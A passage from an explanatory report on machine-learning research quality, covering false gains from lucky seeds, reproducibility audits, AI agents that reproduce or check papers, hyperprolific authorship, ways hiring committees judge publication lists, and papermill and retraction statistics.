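The remedy is to run both methods the same number of times and compare the averages. A false gain of 0.77 or more turns up about one time in seven with one run each, but less than one time in a thousand with ten runs each. Authors should also report the standard deviation so that readers can do this calculation themselves.

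Real scores can vary much more than in this example. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random choices a trained model makes when it writes an answer. Scores on small tests varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. For R1-Distill, a widely used small model, the standard deviation was 4.8 points. With that much variation, the best of ten runs would beat a single run by about 7.4 points on average.

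Several groups had reported improving R1-Distill by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for correct answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested these models on the same hardware and software, with ten seeds for the smallest tests. R1-Distill scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME. The three Open-RS versions, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant. Of the versions based on the smaller R1-Distill model, only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, improved solidly across the tests.

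Other gains held up. Models trained on worked solutions from a larger model improved consistently. One of them, OpenThinker, went from 12.3% to 30.5% on the 2024 questions and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the 2025 questions. The re-test is therefore good evidence against particular claims about small models in early 2025, but not against reinforcement learning in general.

This can easily happen to careful researchers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training one model three times with different seeds. Accuracy varied enough between runs to invalidate five conclusions that the researchers had written down but not yet published. Other measurements, such as whether the model reasoned in Greek, hardly changed, so the researchers could still rely on them.

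### How many variants did the authors try?

Reporting the best of ten versions of a method inflates the result in the same way as reporting the best of ten seeds. The invented helmet paper from the previous section gained 1.4 points by adding a component to an object detector. If that component were the best of a dozen useless ones, and scores vary by the same 0.5 points, it would appear to beat the baseline by about 0.8 points through luck alone, which is more than half the gain. Researchers can avoid most of this inflation by choosing among variants on a separate *validation set* and using the test set only once, at the end.

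Authors can also choose what to report after seeing the results. McGreivy and Hakim measured this using a popular type of neural network that specialists already know is slower than standard programs at simulating fluids. In a random sample of 60 articles about it, only 8% compared its speed with a standard method in the abstract, and 12% did so anywhere in the article. Of the 76 articles that claimed their method was faster or needed less computation, 80% put the comparison in the abstract. Authors seem to mention speed mainly when the result is good.

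The broader literature on these methods looks equally one-sided. In a random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results that were clearly positive or negative. Of these, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both kinds and none reported only negative ones. The re-tests make it hard to believe that this is because the methods nearly always work.

Reviewers should ask authors what else they tried, because readers can't see the experiments that were left out. "We tried eleven other components and none of them helped" is a useful answer, and it should be in the paper. If earlier papers on a method all used the same five datasets and a new paper uses only three of them, a reviewer should also ask what happened on the other two.

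### Does the code produce the table?

Finally, a reader can run the files shared with a paper and check whether they produce the reported numbers, which they often don't. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) describes an older study in which researchers tested only whether shared code would run, not whether its results were correct, and got it to run for just 48.3% of 601 computer science papers. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers by writing the code from scratch, and succeeded with about 63%.

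A more recent study in their summary reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of the 15 that shared just data. This suggests that sharing code helps others reproduce results, but the samples are tiny, and authors who share code may also be more careful in other ways.

Getting exactly the published numbers by rerunning the released code doesn't show that the result is sound. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* points out that the code may contain a bug that improves the result, in which case everyone who runs it will get the same wrong number. A rerun would also reproduce a result that depended on a leaky test set or a lucky seed. A reader with little time may learn more by changing something, such as the seed or the baseline's settings, than by reproducing the table exactly.

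### What AI agents can check

AI agents can now do much of this work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is one of the harder tests of how well they do it. It uses one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, usually the experiment that supported the main claim and needed the least compute. An agent had to obtain that result, within a set tolerance, from whatever the paper's authors had released.

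| What the authors released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent must train the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent must write it | 15% |

These rates probably understate what agents can do, because the test did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have effectively solved an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, which uses only papers whose code is known to work. The agents in RECLAIM also gave up early, using on average only 29% of their computing budget in failed attempts. An agent's failure to reproduce a result is therefore weak evidence against a paper, while a success documented in logs is fairly good evidence that the procedure gives the reported number.

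No paper in RECLAIM had a budget of more than 96 hours on a high-end graphics processor. At the $2 an hour that Salunkhe's team assumed, that would cost $192, plus the cost of running the agent. This is a tiny fraction of what the cancer-biology replications mentioned earlier cost, although most RECLAIM tasks reproduce only one number.

Agents can appear nearly perfect at replicating papers when they are given enough structure and tested on only a few papers. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent turn each paper's claims into a list of targets and record evidence for each one. According to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 targets in 12 runs, but these covered only four papers, and repeated runs differed in how closely they matched the papers' numbers.

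The largest attempt so far took place in summer 2026, when 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers accepted at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) gives results for 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of them and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

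The 51% is a low bar, since the papers had about 16 claims each. The 23% is also hard to interpret. Some supposed refutations were wrong when people checked them, and independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. Many inconclusive cases came from missing files or experiments that were too small. But the agents found real errors, including a flawed theorem and a paper whose code trained the model towards a different goal from the one in its equations. Some authors have confirmed the findings and begun corrections.

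AI can also look for mistakes without running anything. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and the journal TMLR for objective errors, such as wrong formulas and sums that don't add up. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.66 errors per paper. Among NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the increase, since errors in the first ten pages also became more common.

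The researchers examined 316 of the flagged errors and found that 263 were real. The checker also caught 60% of 90 errors they had planted in their own papers. If both rates apply generally, a typical paper has about 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60 = 6.4 objective errors. Most are minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that the checker classified as potentially serious. A flagged error in a formula is therefore little reason to distrust a paper unless the main result depends on it.

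Newer tools find more errors, especially when used together. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is a serious gap, because leaving nine training runs out of a paper is also an omission. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged almost everything would have done well on this test.

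### Psychology's replication crisis, honest error and fraud

In the 2010s, psychologists repeated many published experiments and often failed to find the original effects. Some of the causes of those failures also contribute to papermill-style work in computing. Journals and conferences prefer positive results, authors can choose what to report after seeing the data, and few people check the results. McGreivy and Hakim attribute much of the overoptimism they found to these causes and stress that most of the researchers involved mean well.

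But irreproducible work and papermill-style work are different problems, because readers may still learn nothing from a formulaic paper whose results reproduce exactly. If the leaf student ran both networks ten times and reported the averages, the 0.3-point gain might be real, but the paper would be no more interesting.

A celebrated paper, on the other hand, may not hold up. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 *Nature* paper on cancer that had over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* gives the example of a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022 and whose claims other researchers later publicly contested. Neither paper looks like an attempt to add to a publication count.

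| What is wrong with the paper | Do the authors' files give the reported result? | Would a careful new study agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The result is true but adds nothing | Yes | Yes |
| The authors reported the luckiest of many runs | Yes, with the same seed | Probably not |
| The authors leaked test data by accident | Yes | No, or the gain is smaller |
| The authors invented the numbers | There are no genuine files | Only if they guessed well |

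Rerunning the files would catch only the last of these. A new study would catch the middle two, but a reader needs the questions in the previous section to catch the first.

A failed replication is not by itself evidence of fraud. The Princeton page says that such failures don't mean a team was careless, and that Narayanan has had several in his own work. The authors' response is more informative, because people who made an honest mistake can usually produce their files and find the error, while someone who invented a result has no files to check.

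None of these audits directly measures how often the results of papermill-style work can be reproduced. Most sampled leading conferences or particular research topics, and none compared papers written mainly to raise a publication count with other papers. The closest is the reanalysis of depression papers in the previous section, which did not repeat any of the studies.

The result of a direct study is hard to predict. Weaker venues probably check less, so they may publish more false results. But formulaic papers often use public data and standard software, which should make them unusually easy to reproduce. Someone could settle the question by having agents and people re-test 100 papers from a known template and 100 others from the same venues.

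### Which remedies have worked

Coakley and colleagues used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, and found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. From this they estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they did not rerun any experiments. Their estimate depends on the study that reproduced six of seven papers with code and five of 15 without, and six out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 49% and 97%. The increase in reproducibility is therefore plausible, but much less certain than the well-established increase in sharing.

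Conferences have also introduced checklists that ask authors whether they have described their data, code and experiments. Coakley and colleagues compared reporting trends before and after the checklists were introduced, for seven kinds of information at each of five conferences. Reporting improved faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 cases, about what one would expect by chance. Descriptions of hardware did become more common, especially at NeurIPS, but this was perhaps the easiest item to satisfy, since naming a graphics card takes one sentence.

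That is decent evidence that checklists did not speed up sharing, but they may have helped in other ways. The seven items did not include the number of seeds or how baselines were tuned, which would matter more for false gains.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a more demanding form, the *model info sheet*, on which authors must argue in detail that their model has no leakage. They report that it would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. But they designed the form and already knew about the errors, so this test shows that the form contains the right questions but not that busy authors would answer them well.

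Recommender systems research provides a rough test of whether giving researchers credit for checking results helps. After the 2019 audit, the field's main conference, RecSys, had a track for reproducibility papers. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) reviewed the 51 papers the track accepted between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that they had improved transparency and documentation but done less to change methods. Many extended earlier work instead of strictly repeating it. The baseline problem was still there in 2025, so the track did not solve it, though the problem might have been worse without the track.

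The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 by inviting people, many of them students, to reproduce a published paper. It is now an official track at NeurIPS 2026, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. Papers must first pass review at TMLR, and the organisers say that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a success. The track gives people who check results a credential that hiring committees will recognise. It is too early to know whether the track will deter weak papers, and replication alone did not stop the decline in the simulation described earlier.

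The "Refutations and Critiques" track mentioned in the first section would give critics similar recognition. The main argument for it is that flawed papers, especially those that win prizes, waste the time of people who build on them and encourage others to exaggerate. That seems right, but reviewers would have to check the refutations as carefully as they check the original papers, since some of the supposed refutations in the ICML challenge were wrong.

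The most promising evidence comes from *registered reports*, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology where 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas, but it is too large to dismiss. McGreivy and Hakim want machine-learning journals and conferences to try registered reports. The format would suit an expensive experiment whose result matters either way, but would be awkward for exploratory work where the plan changes often.

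Registered reports would also discourage some formulaic papers, because a reviewer who sees only the plan can ask whether the question is worth answering. But Lee warns that the pressure on researchers will stay the same unless hiring and promotion committees value negative results.

If committees start to reward refutations, they will need to avoid just counting them. The ICML challenge gave two points for either a full refutation or a full reproduction of a claim, so participants had no reason to prefer one answer. However, Hugging Face (2026), which ran the challenge, ranked participants by their total points across all the papers they tested. Participants produced 6,816 reports in 19 days.

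## Judging a researcher with very many papers or co-authors

A very long publication list can belong to an excellent scientist who runs a large laboratory, or to someone who barely looked at most of the papers. A hiring committee can usually tell which in a few hours. It should separate main-track papers from workshop papers, count the papers in two ways, find out what the person did on them, and then read a few and ask the person to explain them.

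### 113 papers in a year

In December 2025 the Guardian reported that Kevin Zhu claimed to have published 113 AI papers that year, about one every three days. 89 of them were due to be presented at NeurIPS that week. Zhu had recently finished a bachelor's degree at Berkeley and runs Algoverse, the paid student research programme mentioned in the first section. Landymore adds in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say* that students pay $3,325 for a 12-week online course, during which Algoverse expects them to submit work to AI conferences.

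The main critic was Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Berkeley. Farid wrote that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers in a year, and told the Guardian that Zhu "could not have possibly meaningfully contributed" to so many. He called the papers a disaster and suspected that AI tools had done most of the work.

Zhu told the newspaper that he helps review the methods and experimental design of projects, and reads and comments on full drafts before submission. He would not confirm or deny that AI had written the papers, but said his teams sometimes used language models for copy-editing. Replying to critics online, he compared the tuition to that of a master's degree and said it pays for mentoring, advice and computing time, with financial aid for some students. He argued that many of the students have no realistic way into a university laboratory. Algoverse also runs a separate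 AI safety fellowship, which is free because philanthropic organisations fund it.

### Separate the main track from the workshops

UBC Computer Science (2025) is a good model for a CV because it counts workshop papers separately, reporting 14 papers at the main NeurIPS conference that year and four at its workshops.

Algoverse (2025) did not make this distinction when it announced in October that NeurIPS had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students, up from seven papers the year before. It described NeurIPS publications as "groundbreaking contributions" and listed the papers under 24 headings, such as "Mechanistic Interpretability", "Urban AI Systems" and "Language Agents Workshop". The headings appear to be workshop names, and none is for the main track. NeurIPS had announced its main-track decisions in September, so any main-track papers should have been on the list. All or nearly all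 of Zhu's 89 papers were therefore probably workshop papers. The exact number is uncertain because the list is shorter than the Guardian's count and covers only papers by students.

The list also has 63 entries but only 54 different titles, because nine papers appear under two headings. Many workshops allow this, but anyone who counts acceptances will count those nine papers twice.

Workshop acceptances are a much weaker credential than 89 main-track papers would be, but they also do less harm. Landymore partly blames people like Zhu for the more than 21,500 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025. But workshops organise their own reviewing, so these papers would have added to the main track's queue only if they had been submitted there first. Zhu seems to be right that Algoverse accounts for very few of the submissions.

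A committee still has to check each paper, because a programme's reputation is a poor guide to where a particular paper appeared. According to Algoverse, one of its programme directors wrote a paper there that ICML accepted for its main conference as a "spotlight".

### Count the papers in two ways

The next step is to work out the full and fractional counts explained earlier. If, for example, each of the 113 papers had six authors (four students and two mentors), Zhu's fractional count would be 113 / 6, or about 19. The real figure depends on each paper's author list.

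Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, provide a standard of comparison, based on computer science papers on arXiv.

| Yearly average | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per author, full counting | 1.54 | 2.36 |
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 |
| Papers per author, fractional counting | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The last row is the first divided by the second. The average author now appears on about 50% more papers than in 2010–2012, but their share of each has shrunk faster, so their fractional output has fallen. Li and colleagues' figures also imply that about 2,500 of the 309,000 people who posted computer science papers in 2025, or 0.8%, had a fractional count above four. A fractional count of 19 would be extraordinary.

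Turning such averages into a hiring requirement would be a mistake. Li and colleagues followed the researchers who had been in the top 5% for first-author papers in 2018–2020 and who published as first authors in both 2021 and 2025. Their average output rose by about a third between those years because some of them now publish far more than before, but the median stayed at two first-author papers a year. A committee that raised its requirement by a third to keep up would reject many researchers who were among the most productive in the field a few years ago and have not slowed down.

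### Find out what the person did

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author has usually supervised it, but theoretical computer scientists often list authors alphabetically. The Algoverse announcement names only the students, so a committee would have to check the papers for Zhu's position. If his name comes last, that would fit his description of his role and would not imply that he ran the experiments.

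Some papers also have a contribution statement. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) describes CRediT, a standard system of 14 roles that authors can claim, such as writing software or supervising. Authors fill in these statements themselves and usually nobody checks them, so they are weak evidence on their own. They are mainly useful for giving an interviewer a specific claim to ask about.

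The committee then has to decide whether the contribution was enough. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) reports that the ACM requires every author to make a significant intellectual contribution and to take full responsibility for the paper. If Zhu spent one full day on each paper, reviewing the design and reading the draft, that would take 113 days, which is possible in a year. Farid's arithmetic is strong evidence against close involvement in every paper, but it doesn't rule out the more limited role Zhu describes.

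Whether that role deserves authorship depends on what Zhu did in that day. If he noticed that a test set was leaking and had the students redo the experiment, most researchers would probably accept him as an author. If he suggested clearer wording, they would expect a line in the acknowledgements. The students' accounts and his comments on the drafts would help to settle this.

### Read a few papers and ask about them

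Three papers are usually enough to start. The candidate can choose one, and the committee can draw the other two at random from the past two years, making sure that the candidate is a middle author on at least one of those two. The earlier questions about templates, baselines and test data apply to these papers too.

The candidate should then explain the papers, with copies to consult, since nobody remembers every number. The questions should suit the role the candidate claims.

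| Claimed role | Useful questions |
|---|---|
| First author | Which approaches failed, and how did you notice? Which result do you trust least? |
| Supervisor | Why was this question worth a student's time? What did you make them change? |
| Middle author | What would be missing from the paper without you? |
| Head of a large programme | Which projects did you stop, and why? How do you find mistakes in work you have no time to repeat? |

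Good answers about three papers drawn at random are much better evidence of a researcher's contribution than any count of papers or co-authors. Poor answers about one old paper mean little, because people forget things and get nervous in interviews. A researcher who can't explain any of the three probably didn't contribute much to the rest either.

A paper's student authors deserve a separate judgement. Algoverse openly aims to improve its participants' chances of admission to top universities, so admissions officers have good reason to ask what an applicant did. But a 17-year-old who ran a real experiment and can explain why it partly failed has done something impressive, even if the director's name is on a hundred similar papers.

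### People who publish every few days

Worries about such records are older than the AI boom. In *The scientists who publish a paper every five days*, Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack (2018) searched for *hyperprolific* authors, those with more than 72 full papers in a single calendar year. They found over 9,000 between 2000 and 2016, of whom 86% were in physics, where huge collaborations list every member as an author. They excluded physicists, and Chinese and Korean names because the database often merged different people with the same name. That left 265 authors. The number who were hyperprolific in a given year grew about 20-fold between 2001 and 2014, while the total number of authors grew 2.5-fold.

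Ioannidis and colleagues stressed that they had no evidence of wrongdoing. They asked all 265 researchers how they published so many papers, and 81 replied. Their explanations included hard work, love of research, leading several teams, mentoring many young researchers, access to large datasets, generosity in sharing and sleeping only a few hours a night.

A second survey asked the people who had been hyperprolific in 2016 about the Vancouver criteria, a medical standard under which an author must help with the research, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept responsibility for the contents. Of the 27 who completed it, 19 admitted failing at least one criterion in more than a quarter of their papers. They most often failed the one about responsibility for the contents. However, 16 of the 27 said they had contributed more than any other author to at least 25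 of that year's papers. The sample is tiny, and people with more to hide were presumably less likely to answer.

The number of hyper-prolific authors has kept rising. *Evolving patterns of extreme publishing behavior across science* (2024) counted 1,226 authors outside physics who published more than 60 papers in 2022. Grove (2026), in *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?*, cites a newer study that used a threshold of 40 papers a year and found 2,517 such authors in 2019 and 4,189 in 2023. That is an increase of 66%, while total publications grew by 15%.

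Azad and Banu examined 87,137 papers from 11 leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2023. One author had over 80 papers across those conferences in 2023. At CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, the 1% of authors who had at least five papers there that year appeared on more than half of all the papers.

That last figure sounds worse than it is. Suppose a professor supervises 40 students, who write ten papers in groups of four, and is the last author on all of them. The professor is one of 41 authors, or 2.4%, and appears on 100% of the papers, but that doesn't mean the students did nothing. The figure shows that supervision is concentrated among a few people. At 80 papers a year, it is fair to ask whether each student gets enough of it.

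Some evidence also makes it hard to argue that hyperprolific authors mostly produce junk. *Evolving patterns of extreme publishing behavior across science* reports that 67% of those outside physics rank in the top 2% of authors on a citation measure that adjusts for co-authorship and position on the author list. Giovanni Abramo, who studies research evaluation, told Grove that hyperprolific authors' papers have more impact on average than those of comparable colleagues. Abramo thinks the likely reasons are large networks, money and staff, so the higher impact doesn't show that the prolific author improved each paper.

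Some roles naturally produce long publication lists. *A survey of biomedical journals to detect editorial bias and nepotistic behavior* gives as examples someone who does the statistical analysis for many teams and a senior researcher who oversees several projects. In computing, an equivalent would be an engineer who maintains the software that a laboratory uses for all its experiments. These people can usually say exactly what they did on each paper, even if it was the same thing every time.

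### Why author lists have grown

Cunningham and colleagues analysed 17 million journal articles and found that the average number of authors on a computer science article rose from 2.6 in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024. This is close to what Li and colleagues found for arXiv papers, so the trend is well established, though its causes are less clear.

Many of the proposed explanations for longer author lists are innocent. Research groups have more money and staff, the internet makes it easier to work with people elsewhere, and more projects need specialists from several fields. But the need for specialists from several fields can't explain all of the growth, since Cunningham and colleagues found that author lists have also lengthened steadily in journals that mostly publish work from a single field.

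A less innocent explanation is *gift authorship*, which means listing somebody who did not contribute enough to be an author. The recipient may be a head of department who expects it or a student who needs another paper. Nobody pays for the authorship, and the recipient usually works with the other authors, so the checks for unlikely groups of co-authors in bought papers will not detect it. Adding an author does not reduce the others' credit under full counting, but under fractional counting, adding an idle fourth author to a three-person paper reduces everyone else's share from a third to a quarter.

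Cunningham and colleagues suspect that gift authorship is now common. Across all fields, fractional output per author fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020. They argue that better tools should have made up for the extra effort of working in larger teams, so some listed authors may be doing little. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because each paper may now take more work.

A field that attracts many newcomers can also have low average output per author, even if nobody gives authorship away. Li and colleagues found that people who posted computer science papers in both 2021 and 2025 raised their fractional output from 0.70 to 0.99. The overall average hardly changed, because authors who had joined since 2021 averaged only 0.33.

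Some very long author lists are legitimate. A particle physics paper can have over 1,000 authors, and everyone in the field understands that being listed means someone was part of the team. Technical reports on large AI models may also list hundreds of people, including those who gathered the training data, kept the computers running or tested the model for dangerous behaviour.

Neither way of counting suits these reports. Full counting gives each of 500 people a whole paper, while fractional counting gives each of them 0.002 of one, even those who spent two years on it. It is better to leave such reports out of the count and ask which part of the model the candidate worked on. One scientist who replied to Ioannidis and colleagues already does something like this and does not list consortium papers as their own.

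### Papers with one author

Committees used to have good reason to value single-author papers, because there was no doubt about who had done the work. That reason is disappearing because AI systems can write entire papers, so one person can put their name on a paper they have hardly read. The NeurIPS chairs who screened position papers for AI writing already treated several single-author submissions from one person as grounds for a stricter rule.

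Having several co-authors who know the subject may be a mildly good sign, because at least one of them might have checked the result. But each may have left the checking to someone else.

Solo papers also cause a problem for fractional counting, which Abramo recommends for hiring, promotion and funding. Someone who generates ten papers with AI and submits them alone gets a fractional count of ten, while a member of a five-person team that carefully writes ten papers gets two. Fractional counting still discourages gift authorship, but it now rewards people for working without colleagues who might have caught their mistakes. An interview about the paper avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on how many people or machines helped to write it.

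### Hiring people on a few papers

Several reformers want committees to stop counting papers altogether. Shaw and colleagues report that the Computing Research Association has called for evaluation based on three to five papers. They also mention a proposal by John Hopcroft, a theoretical computer scientist, that evaluators should draw three papers at random from a researcher's CV.

The two proposals create quite different incentives. Suppose two candidates have five strong papers each, and the second also has 20 weak ones.

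| How the committee judges | Five strong papers | Five strong and 20 weak papers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 5 | 25 |
| Reads three that the candidate chooses | 3 strong | 3 strong |
| Reads three drawn at random | 3 strong | 0.6 strong on average, and none half the time |

If candidates choose which papers the committee reads, weak papers no longer help them but don't hurt them. Quick work may still help a little, because somebody who writes 25 papers has more chances of getting lucky than somebody who writes five. Hopcroft's proposal is the only one of the three that penalises candidates for adding weak papers, because it draws papers at random and each weak one makes the committee less likely to see a strong one.

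But a random draw is also unreliable. If a committee draws three papers from a candidate with five strong and five weak ones, it has an 8% chance of seeing only strong papers and the same chance of seeing only weak ones. Random draws could also discourage people from publishing a modest replication or a first attempt as a student. A sensible compromise would be for the candidate to choose two or three papers and the committee to draw one or two more at random.

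Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* describes a November 2026 proposal by a group of theory faculty for hiring in light of AI. They urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. The test matters more than the limit, because a candidate could have three excellent papers that an AI system wrote. The proposal is too recent to know whether departments will follow it.

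The older reforms have had time to work, but the evidence for them is not encouraging. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the Computing Research Association's advice has not succeeded on its own, because rankings, funders and employers still reward quantity. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. They suggest that employers should publish better criteria and follow them.

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, known as DORA, asks institutions not to judge researchers by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. This is good advice, but a computing department could follow it and still judge researchers by counting their NeurIPS papers, since NeurIPS is a conference. Adoption is also uneven. Bruce Macfarlane, a dean at the Education University of Hong Kong, told Grove that very few East Asian institutions have signed DORA.

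China banned cash rewards for papers in 2020, according to Proto (2021). Two years later it still had more authors with over 60 papers a year than any other country, excluding physics. In November 2025 the data company Clarivate excluded 432 people from its list of highly cited researchers because they published so much, and most of them had an affiliation in mainland China. These figures suggest that cash was only one of the incentives. A researcher who no longer gets a bonus for a paper may still need the paper for a promotion. The figures don't show that the ban failed, since China has very many researchers and might have had even more such authors without it.

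The most serious objection to reading only a few papers is that it may favour people with famous names and advisers. A committee with less to go on may rely more on recommendation letters and the reputation of a candidate's laboratory. The candidate's best three papers may also owe a lot to a brilliant supervisor. Someone from an unknown university might otherwise have been noticed for a long list of decent papers.

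This is partly true, but counting papers also favours students in large, well-funded groups, whose lists grow faster because they have more chances to join other people's projects. Asking candidates to explain their papers in person should help those who did the work themselves, wherever they did it.

The objection is stronger at the first stage of hiring. If 300 people apply and each paper takes an hour, reading three papers from everyone would take 900 hours, or 150 for each member of a committee of six. Reading three each from a shortlist of 20 would take only ten hours per member, but somebody has to choose the 20, and may well look for familiar names and long publication lists. The committee could instead ask every applicant for one page, without names, on what their best paper found and what they did for it. At ten minutes a page, that would add about eight hours per member.

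## Measuring the effect on the literature

Nobody knows how many papermill papers exist, because researchers can count only what someone has noticed: papers that specialists suspect, retracted papers, and references to works that do not exist. All three counts have grown much faster than the literature as a whole, though closer scrutiny probably explains part of the growth. The damage these papers do is harder to measure.

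### How fast suspect papers are growing

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, merged several lists of suspected papermill papers from all of science. Specialists usually find such papers by looking for unexpected similarities between articles in different journals. The merged list of 32,786 papers also includes papers with tortured phrases from the Problematic Paper Screener. The team compared the list's growth with that of other groups of papers.

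| Group of papers | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected papermill papers | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
| Papers with comments on PubPeer | 3.6 years | 3.2-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

The last column is 2^(6/d), where d is the doubling time in years. The number of suspected papers doubles four times in six years, which is a 16-fold increase (2⁴). At these rates, their share of the literature would rise about 12-fold in the same period.

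This growth can't last, because if one paper in 500 were suspect today, the same rates would make every paper suspect in about 15 years. Richardson and colleagues projected the trends forward from 2020, so the doubling times mostly describe the years before ChatGPT. They also concede that specialists may have become better at finding such papers, and that organised fraud may always have been common.

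One of their comparisons partly deals with this problem. They looked at several closely related areas of RNA biology and used the correction rate to measure how carefully people re-examine papers in each. The rate was between 1.5% and 2.5% in every area, so readers seem to check them about equally. But only about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR had been retracted, compared with a peak of around 4% in the worst areas. Differences in scrutiny could hardly explain a 40-fold gap. The same comparison would be useful in computing, for example between object detection and a less popular topic.

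### Suspect, retracted and bad papers

*The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (Lou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one field that papermills have targeted heavily. Of the field's 153,943 papers, publishers had retracted 2,961 (1.9%), and 9,108 (5.9%) had comments on PubPeer.

The two groups overlap, but 6,491 papers had comments and no retraction. Lou and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 of these and found that the comments on 95 raised serious concerns, such as manipulated images, invented data or missing ethical approval. Publishers later retracted seven of the 100. Counting retractions in this field therefore misses most of the papers that people have good reason to distrust.

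Retractions also include papers that no mill produced. Lou and colleagues could connect only 1,165 of the 2,961 retracted papers to papermills, and errors were among the reasons for retracting 298. Across all of science, Richardson and colleagues found 29,956 of their suspected papermill papers in a large publication database, and publishers had retracted 28.7% of those.

Bad papers are probably the largest group, and nobody has counted them. The invented leaf-disease paper from the first section adds nothing to what readers know, but it would not appear on a list of suspect papers and no publisher would retract it. By contrast, a publisher might well retract the paper for which a company ran a sound experiment and sold all four author places, even though its results are correct.

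### What retraction counts measure

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compares 46,087 retractions. The table shows seven of the ten publishers. The delay is the time from publication to retraction.

| Publisher | Retractions | Per 10,000 papers | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320 | 480 days |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 284 | 651 days |
| PLOS | 1,080 | 27 | 1,568 days |
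| IEEE | 10,094 | 18 | 41 days |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9 | 643 days |
| ACM | 354 | 6 | 189 days |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4 | 558 days |

Hindawi's retraction rate is 80 times Elsevier's, but a publisher's rate depends on how thoroughly it investigates as well as on how many fake papers it has published. Wiley bought Hindawi in January 2021, and most of the retractions came in a surge in 2022 and 2023, as investigators worked through papers that mills had placed in Hindawi's journals. A publisher that never investigated would have a much lower rate, so the ratio doesn't show that a Hindawi paper was 80 times as likely to be fake.

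The surge also distorts figures for papermills in general. In *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles*, Michelle Cheng and two colleagues found 10,409 retracted papermill papers up to 2024, with a large spike in 2023, according to Price (2026). Oppenlaender's data, from the same database, link 7,393 Hindawi retractions to papermills, so one publisher probably accounts for about 70% of the total. The most common keywords changed from biomedical terms like "cells" and "cancer" in 2011–2016 to "model", "data" and "algorithm" in 2021–2024, which may partly reflect which journals Hindawi cleaned up rather than a move into computing. The finding that 88% of these papers came from China may be skewed in the same way.

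ACM and IEEE, the two big computing societies, publish on the same subjects and draw on many of the same authors, but ACM's retraction rate is a third of IEEE's. Of ACM's 354 retractions, 347 date from a single quarter of 2021, when it withdrew the proceedings of two conferences with compromised peer review. It has retracted almost nothing for plagiarism or invented data. Oppenlaender says ACM may have less misconduct, but thinks the more likely explanation is its policy, which sets an "extremely high" threshold for retraction. ACM also moves some removed papers to a private archive that outsiders cannot check.

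The counts of tortured phrases described earlier give some support to the explanation that ACM has fewer fake papers, because even its worst conference had very few papers full of these phrases. ACM may also be more reluctant to retract the fake papers it has.

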